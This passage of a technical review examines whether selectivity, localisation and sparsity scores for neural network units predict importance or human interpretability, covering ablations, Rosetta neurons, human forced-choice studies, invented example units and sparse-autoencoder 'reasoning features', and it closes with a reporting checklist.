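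Ranadive and colleagues applied the penalty to the early and intermediate layers at $\alpha = -20$, far stronger than most of the earlier settings. When they applied it from the beginning, accuracy suffered and did not recover while the penalty stayed on. When they started it after five epochs, the network performed almost as well as an ordinary one, and starting after just one epoch was also nearly harmless, so the first epoch seems to be the critical period. A network penalised only for the first four epochs eventually caught up.

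This is compatible with the earlier results because the penalties differed in strength and timing. At $\alpha = -1$, the setting that had worked best for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, penalising selectivity from the start of training made little difference to ResNet-50. Mild suppression throughout training and strong suppression after the first epoch can both be harmless, even if strong suppression at the start is not. Selectivity in the early and intermediate layers of a trained network may therefore be left over from a stage of training that the network needed.

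The ablation results support part of this account. In the early and intermediate layers, removing the most selective units first did more damage in early epochs than in later ones, although this was not clear in one of the three groups of layers. But removing units at random did even more damage in these layers at every epoch. Selective units were more important than random ones throughout training only in the last group of layers.

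The strong penalty may also interfere with early learning in some way other than by removing selectivity. A network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9. At $\alpha = -20$, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds a penalty of 7, so changing selectivity can affect the total loss as much as learning to classify. However, rewarding selectivity in the early epochs didn't help either, and applying the penalty from the second epoch did no harm, which suggests that the size of the penalty is not a sufficient explanation.

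### Raising the score without changing the network

These experiments give reason for caution about using selectivity as a proxy for what a network needs. If training can cut a selectivity score to a third without reducing accuracy, the original score was not necessary for that accuracy. Similarly, equalising the training signal in Sager and colleagues' addition networks raised the participation ratio sharply and reduced accuracy only slightly.

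Optimising a score creates a further problem, because the score may improve without any change in what the network computes. For example, a ReLU unit whose activation never falls below 10 might have a mean of 12.0 for its preferred class and 10.4 for the others, giving a class selectivity index of 1.6/22.4, or 0.07. Lowering its bias by 10 reduces the means to 2.0 and 0.4 and raises the index to 0.67. Adjusting the next layer's biases can cancel this change, so the network gives exactly the same output for every image and the higher index does not make it any easier to understand.

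Leavitt and Morcos's penalised networks did more than shift their activations in this way, since canonical correlation analysis also ignores such shifts and still found a difference. A study that trains for a proxy needs a check of this kind and a score that was not part of the objective. If it claims that the units have become more important, it also needs an ablation test by layer and by class. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos object more generally to studies that assume, without testing, that a property of a single neuron matters to the network's behaviour. Testing whether people find the resulting units easier to understand requires a separate experiment.

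### Newer and larger models

The evidence so far comes from image classifiers that are small and old by current standards. Results for language models are fewer and less consistent. Leavitt and Morcos cite one study in which removing units selective for linguistic properties did more damage than removing less selective units, and another in which removing a "sentiment neuron" had mixed effects. Among Munigety's ten name features in GPT-2 small, more selective features tended to matter less.

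Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied much larger models, with up to 30 billion parameters for language and 5 billion for vision. They ran the same inputs through two independently trained models and looked for pairs of neurons that were each other's closest match by correlation, which they call Rosetta neurons. The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of all neurons falls by about 60%. Untrained models had very few matches and no such trend.

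In the language models, Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity from the weights. They compared each neuron's output direction with the direction for every token in the vocabulary, and computed the excess kurtosis of the similarities, which is high when a few tokens stand out. The average excess kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero for the rest. In the vision models, they used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the 20 images that most activated each neuron shared a single visual feature. The proportion of neurons whose images shared one rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and fell for the others.

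An average over all neurons could hide this split, because the selective group makes up a shrinking share of the total. Dravid and colleagues describe both measures as proxies suitable for relative trends. Kurtosis, like other concentration scores, does not measure whether the tokens that stand out are related.

Dravid and colleagues used a Rosetta neuron from Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in several languages. The selection had an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means that it contained all the JavaScript and nothing else. Another neuron that fired on JavaScript but had no match scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection. The Rosetta neuron therefore detects JavaScript very well, but the test does not show whether Pythia relies on it when predicting code.

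Dravid and colleagues assume a link between selectivity and importance when they explain the trend. In their mathematical model, features compete for a limited number of neurons, and those that reduce the network's error most are represented most cleanly. If the importance of the $r$-th feature falls as $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1, the number of features clean enough to match between models grows as $N^{1/\beta}$ for $N$ neurons. The observed exponents correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. The model predicts the growing gap in selectivity, but fitting the number of matches well does not establish that Rosetta neurons matter more. Removing equal numbers of Rosetta and other neurons from the same layer would test that directly.

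## Checking the scores against human understanding

Ablation can show that a network depends on a unit, but not whether anyone could describe what the unit detects. Testing that requires human judges, or an automated judge whose answers agree with theirs. Current tests have different requirements, so a feature can pass one and fail another.

### What the tests ask

In the two-image forced choice from the first section, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating example images. Participants only had to match a new image to the strong set, so a feature could score well even if it had no convenient name.

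In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested whether a language model could find the intruder among five texts, four on which a component of a weight matrix fires and one from a different component. The score is the fraction of intruders found, so guessing would score 0.20. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, components from their own method scored 0.62, while components from an earlier method did no better than guessing. A component that fires on a single word passes this test easily, because its four examples all contain that word.

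Other tests rate how well an explanation fits. Templeton and colleagues had a language model score texts on which a feature fires against the feature's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). The scoring leaves out texts that match the description but don't make the feature fire. The unit from the first section that fires on one in twenty images of a 3 could therefore get the top score for the description "the digit 3".

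Scores from these tests start from different levels of chance. If a judge recognises the pattern on a fraction $q$ of trials and guesses on the rest, the expected score is

$$s = q + (1-q)c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

where $c$ is the guessing rate. A forced-choice score of 0.80 corresponds to a $q$ of 0.60, and an intruder score of 0.62 to a $q$ of about 0.53. Most of the gap between the raw scores comes from the guessing rate.

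These tests all concern what makes a feature fire, but its effect on later layers may have a different meaning. Cao and colleagues checked this separately by having a language model compare the texts that activate each component with the texts that activate the downstream feature it affects most. They then subtracted the score that random pairings received.

### Human scores for nine vision models

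For their main experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues sampled 84 units from each of nine image models, and their published data cover 767 units. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The researchers picked a layer at random before picking a unit, so that wide late layers would not dominate the sample. They left out the first convolutional layers, whose filters people can inspect directly.

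More than 1,900 crowd workers completed 133,310 trials. The analysis kept the 76,000 that passed attention checks, such as questions with obvious answers and limits on how fast someone could finish. Each unit received 30 valid responses per condition.

With photographs as the examples, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time, and accuracy differed little between models. Participants did slightly worse on the newer ConvNeXt and vision transformer models than on GoogLeNet. Computer-generated images designed to activate the unit helped less than photographs in every model where the researchers tried them.

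The 80% comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images are also among those that activate the unit most and least. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the experiment with new images from less extreme points in the unit's activation range. Scores fell sharply at the 99th percentile, almost to chance with computer-generated examples, and fell further at the 95th and 85th. A unit's score on the easy task did not predict well how much its score would drop on the harder ones.

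The harder task would be unfair if moderate activations had a different cause from strong ones. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations has a single peak and smooth tails, with no separate bump for the strongest images. This makes a different cause less likely but doesn't rule it out, because two causes that produce overlapping ranges of activation would also give a smooth curve. Either way, people who can recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly may still be unable to predict its moderate activations.

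### Whether contrast or sparseness predicts the human score

Units within a model differed from each other much more than the models did. Zimmermann and colleagues could not explain these differences by how clearly a unit's activation peaks at one spot or by how rarely the unit fires.

To measure the first property, they computed the local contrast of each channel's activation map. Its rank correlation with the human score was between −0.24 and 0.14, depending on the model. For the second, they computed the average fraction of positions in the map with no positive activation, and the fraction of images on which the whole map has none. Neither was strongly related to the human score.

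With 84 units, a true correlation of zero would produce values between about −0.21 and 0.21 in 95% of samples. The results for contrast are therefore close to what we would expect if there were no relationship, although a correlation of 0.2 in any one model would be easy to miss. Noise in the human scores is too small to hide a much stronger correlation. A score of 80% correct from thirty responses has a standard error of about 0.07, and scores in the pilot study had a standard deviation of 0.15 across units. Correcting for this noise would change a correlation of −0.24 only to about −0.28.

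These measures are related to the ones in this report but use different formulas. Local contrast depends on where activations are, which the energy share and the participation ratio ignore. Counting zeros ignores how large the other activations are. For example, suppose a 7 by 7 map has an activation of 10 at one position and 0.01 at the other 48. It has no zeros, so its sparseness is the lowest possible, but the effective support of its activations is almost exactly 1. All three measures in the appendix describe activations rather than weights, and none of them uses class labels.

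The appendix therefore doesn't settle whether effective support or class selectivity predicts human understanding. But Zimmermann and colleagues found no good evidence that concentrated or rare responses are easier to recognise, and that assumption is a common reason for expecting localisation scores to predict understanding.

### Replacing the participants with a program

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, automated the forced choice. Their program compares each new image with the nine strongly activating ones and picks the image with the closest match. It computes visual similarity from another network's activations. On the human data for ResNet-50, the program's agreement with participants reached an AUC of 0.71 in early layers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was weaker in later layers.

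They then scored features by the average similarity among the five images that activate each one most. Directions found by K-means clustering of the activations scored higher than single neurons. This suggests that neurons are not the most readable directions in a layer, but the human check only partly supports that conclusion, because participants judged single neurons in a network trained on ImageNet, while the comparison used an early layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. The check also tested choices on individual trials rather than the five-image score.

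### Synthetic images and selective units

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* compared selectivity measures and also tested people's understanding in a different way. For each of 3,299 units in AlexNet, an image generator produced 100 pictures that strongly activate the unit. Five or six people looked at each set and said whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common, and if so, what it was.

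| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Of those units, human label matches the preferred class |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 (convolutional) | 21.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| fc6 (fully connected) | 21.0% | 3.1% | 18.9% |
| fc8 (output) | 71.2% | 59.3% | 94.6% |

Training assigns each unit in the output layer a class, so this layer can be used to check the method. People usually recognised the class, so the generator and the question work when a unit represents an object.

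The few recognisable hidden units are probably not due to chance. If people judging conv5 units had said "yes" at random 21.7% of the time, fewer than 1% of units would have reached 80% agreement. But what people saw often had little to do with the class identified by the index. For one conv5 unit, everyone saw dogs, and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but its highest class mean was for computer monitors. The 0% for conv5 comes from only about 11 units, so the figure for fc6, which comes from about 63, is more reliable. *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* had also found that interpretable images in the hidden layers were not associated with high selectivity.

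These percentages are low partly because the practice examples taught people to answer "no" when the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture. A clear stripe detector would therefore count as uninterpretable. Gale and colleagues measured how many hidden units appear to detect objects, a narrower category than units people can understand.

### Evidence that favours strong and sparse features

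Results from sparse autoencoders give some support to the idea that energy or sparsity correlates with interpretability. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 30,000 features on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They used another CLIP model to score each feature's clarity, meaning how visually similar the 20 images that activate it most are to one another. Across 17,455 features, clarity had a correlation of 0.75 with how strongly those images activated the feature.

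Each feature's direction has length 1, so the square of its activation is the energy it contributes to CLIP's description of the image. Features that contribute a lot of energy to their best images therefore tend to have similar-looking best images. Most features had both low activation and low clarity, so the correlation between the two may come in large part from the difference between well-formed features and a large number of weak ones.

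Clarity is an automated score, although the SemanticLens paper that introduced it compared it with what participants perceived. The score is higher when a feature's example images resemble each other, whatever the reason. Twenty photographs with the same watermark could score high if the similarity measure picks up watermarks, while a feature that responds to several kinds of object with the same function might score low.

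Dreyer and colleagues also found that features that fire more often tended to be clearer, which they note contradicts the common assumption that sparsity promotes interpretability. Using the top 20 images for every feature may explain some of this. Those 20 include most of the weak responses of a feature that fires on 25 images, but only the strongest 0.2% of responses of a feature that fires on 10,000. The more frequent feature would look clearer even if both were equally consistent, so a fair comparison would use the same fraction of each feature's activating images.

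Human ratings also provide direct evidence that sparse autoencoder features are easier to interpret than neurons. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) studied vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. For each layer, raters judged 640 displays without knowing whether they came from neurons or autoencoder features, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each was interpretable. The researchers rated the displays themselves, then repeated the test with 16 people from outside the field. Both groups rated the features higher than the neurons in every layer.

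The ratings measure whether people thought they saw a pattern, not whether they could use it to predict anything. The effort needed to see a pattern also affected the ratings. The middle layers scored lowest, and the researchers found that many features there respond to things that take work to recognise, such as the gap between two objects or a vanishing point.

The comparison between features and neurons doesn't show that sparser features are clearer. An autoencoder changes the directions under study, their number and how often they fire, and any of these changes could make the features easier to interpret. A sparsity score could still fail to rank features by clarity within one autoencoder, which is how most papers use it. The results on CLIP suggest that ranking features by how rarely they fire might even put the clearer ones last.

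### Four invented units

A few cases with known answers show where the scores go wrong. Suppose a network classifies greyscale photographs of 28 by 28 pixels into ten classes, with 1,000 test images per class. Four of its first-layer units work as follows:

- **Noisy pixel.** All the weight is on one corner pixel, which a faulty sensor turns white in 1% of images at random. The unit fires only on those images.
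- **Brightness.** Every pixel has the same positive weight. The mean activation is 1.2 for the brightest class and averages 1.0 for the others.
- **Water.** The bottom seven rows have equal weights and the rest have none. The unit has an activation of 2 when sunlit water fills this strip, which happens in 90% of ship photographs and 1% of the others, and is silent otherwise.
- **Edge.** In a 6 by 6 patch, the top three rows have weights of 1 and the bottom three have weights of −1. The unit responds to a light area above a dark one. Its mean activation is 1.1 for its top class and averages 1.0 for the others.

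| Unit | Top-decile share | Effective support | Class selectivity index | What people would probably conclude from its top images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy pixel | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | Nothing, unless they notice the white dot |
| Brightness | 0.10 | 784 | 0.09 | It responds to bright pictures |
| Water | 0.40 | 196 | 0.98 | It responds to ships |
| Edge | 1 | 36 | 0.05 | Little from whole images, more from close-ups of the patch |

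The noisy pixel has the best possible localisation scores. Its selectivity index is typical of a unit that fires at random on 1% of images, yet it is slightly higher than the average of 0.22 that Leavitt and Morcos reported for the units of a trained ResNet20. The index is just as high when the labels are shuffled, so it doesn't reflect a real preference for any class.

A null baseline doesn't reveal the problem with the localisation scores, however. Random weights are far more spread out, so a support of 1 looks even more impressive by comparison. The unit is localised, but that doesn't show it has learned something useful. Removing the unit would test whether it has, as would trying it on photographs from another camera. A forced-choice test might not, since anyone who notices the white dot could answer every question correctly.

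The brightness unit, like the ink-measuring unit in the first section, scores badly on all three measures, although people could easily predict its behaviour. Someone who used any of the scores to choose units to study would discard it. Changing the coordinates to frequencies corrects the localisation scores, as it does for waves, because a constant pattern has only one nonzero Fourier coefficient. For selectivity, one can replace the class labels with the property itself and plot the unit's activation against each image's average brightness. The points would lie on a straight line wherever the unit is active.

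**The water unit** is the most dangerous of the four, because a better measure of selectivity would still make it look like a ship detector. It fires on 90% of images with ships and 1% of images without them, and about 91% of the images it fires on show ships. A comparison with shuffled labels would confirm that the relationship is real. People would also do well on the forced choice, and many would explain their answers by saying the unit detects ships.

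Only images that show ships without water, or water without ships, can expose the error. The unit would not respond to a ship in dry dock but would respond to an empty sunlit sea. In a forced choice over which of those two images activates the unit, participants who had concluded that it detects ships would always choose the wrong one, and those who had concluded that it detects water would choose correctly.

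Dreyer and colleagues found a comparable case in a classifier that uses a medical version of CLIP to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. Two of the features that contributed most to the answer "not melanoma" responded to a red or pink tint in the background. Adding red to the test images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised accuracy on other images from 68.1% to 82.8%. After the researchers retrained the classifier with random changes along the red direction, adding red lowered accuracy on melanomas by about 5 points instead of 21.

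The edge unit gets sensible localisation scores, but its selectivity index is close to zero because photographs of every class contain edges. The low index is a poor guide to the unit's value to the network, as it is for other units in early layers.

Researchers can find out what such a unit detects by varying one property of the input and recording the response. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* did this with curves at different angles. Each curve detector in the second layer responded to a particular angle, and together they covered the full range. The study also found that early features that seem meaningless in whole images make sense when people see the patch that activates them. One responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fell inside a single patch. Gale and colleagues' raters would have had to answer "no" for all of these features.

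### Supposed reasoning features

Research on how language models reason faces a problem much like that of the water unit. To find features involved in reasoning, researchers often compare activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on ordinary text and keep the features that differ most. This is a selectivity score with two classes. Step-by-step solutions are also full of words such as "wait", "but" and "let", so the method would also keep a feature that detects those words.

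Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this on 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they selected the 100 autoencoder features with the largest difference in mean activation, measured in standard deviations. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into ordinary web text that contained no reasoning.

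Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features responded to the inserted tokens, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the 14 combinations the paper reports most fully, between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations. The researchers tried several ways of inserting tokens and classified each feature by its strongest result, which tends to raise these figures. But many of the effects are too large for that to explain, and they show directly that a few words are enough to activate the feature.

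For each feature that did not respond, a language model proposed what the feature might detect. It then wrote texts without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that should preserve the meaning without activating it. None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that open an explanation, such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

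This second result is weaker than it sounds because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a search that long might find some for almost any feature, including a useful one. Zero out of 248 is good evidence that no single feature tracked reasoning regardless of wording, but it doesn't show that the features carry no information about reasoning. Ma and colleagues leave open the possibility that this information is spread over many features.

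They also offer a reason why sparse methods might favour cues. Suppose the activation on a piece of reasoning is

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

where $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and $\mathbf{g}$ is a random vector with an average energy of 1, spread over $k-1$ other directions. It represents everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another. A sparse code minimises the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. When the directions are perpendicular, this moves every coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and removes those smaller than $\lambda/2$. The expected energy that survives from $b\,\mathbf{g}$ is at most

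$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, with 100 directions for the varying part, so that both parts have the same energy on average. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64% of its energy. The other coefficients have a typical size of 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, and by the bound at most about 5% of their energy survives. With 400 directions, less than 0.01% would survive. The sparse code therefore keeps much more of the part that was concentrated in one direction.

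The calculation assumes an ideal set of directions and leaves out how an autoencoder learns them, so it shows only that the mechanism is possible. If the mechanism operates in practice, a high concentration score may mean that the feature has captured a cue that accompanies the behaviour but not the behaviour itself.

A feature can spread its activation over hundreds of different tokens and still need only one of them to fire, so a low concentration score doesn't show that it represents reasoning. Ma and colleagues measured what fraction of each feature's activation falls on its 30 most activating tokens, a top-k share computed over tokens. They focused on middle and later layers partly because this share was lowest in the middle layers, which made those layers the most likely place to find real reasoning features. Many of the features they found there still responded to a few inserted tokens.

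### A procedure for checking and reporting

1. **Write down the claim before choosing a score.** "The weights are localised", "the unit prefers one class", "the network needs the unit" and "people can predict the unit" need different evidence.
2. **Define the score completely.** Give the list of numbers, the coordinates, the formula and any centring or rescaling. For a top-k share, add $k$ and $n$. For selectivity, add the number of classes, the images per class and the fraction of images that activate the unit.
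3. **Report the null baseline next to the score.** Use fresh initial weights for localisation, shuffled labels for selectivity, and an untrained copy of the network for any claim about what training produced.
4. **Inspect features chosen at random.** Draw some from the top, middle and bottom of the score's range, and look at their weights, their strongest inputs and some inputs that activate them moderately. If the features at the bottom are just as easy to describe, the score is not measuring interpretability.
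5. **Try to break the description.** Collect or construct inputs that have the supposed category without its usual cue, and the cue without the category. For text, insert the feature's favourite tokens into unrelated passages and paraphrase the passages that activate it.
6. **Ablate the feature if the claim is about importance.** Measure the damage for each class, and compare it with the damage from removing other units in the same layer.
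7. **Test the score against people if the claim is about understanding.** The responses that Zimmermann and colleagues published make a good start, because anyone can compute a new score for the same units and correlate it with the human results without recruiting participants. Calculate the correlation within each model and layer type, and include the harder image pairs where they exist.
8. **Make a new human study large enough.** To estimate a correlation near zero to within about 0.1 takes roughly 400 units. With 30 responses each, that is 12,000 responses, or about 1,400 US dollars at the rate implied by Zimmermann and colleagues' estimate for GoogLeNet. If a study on that scale is out of reach, report the score as localisation or selectivity and leave the word "interpretable" out of the claim.
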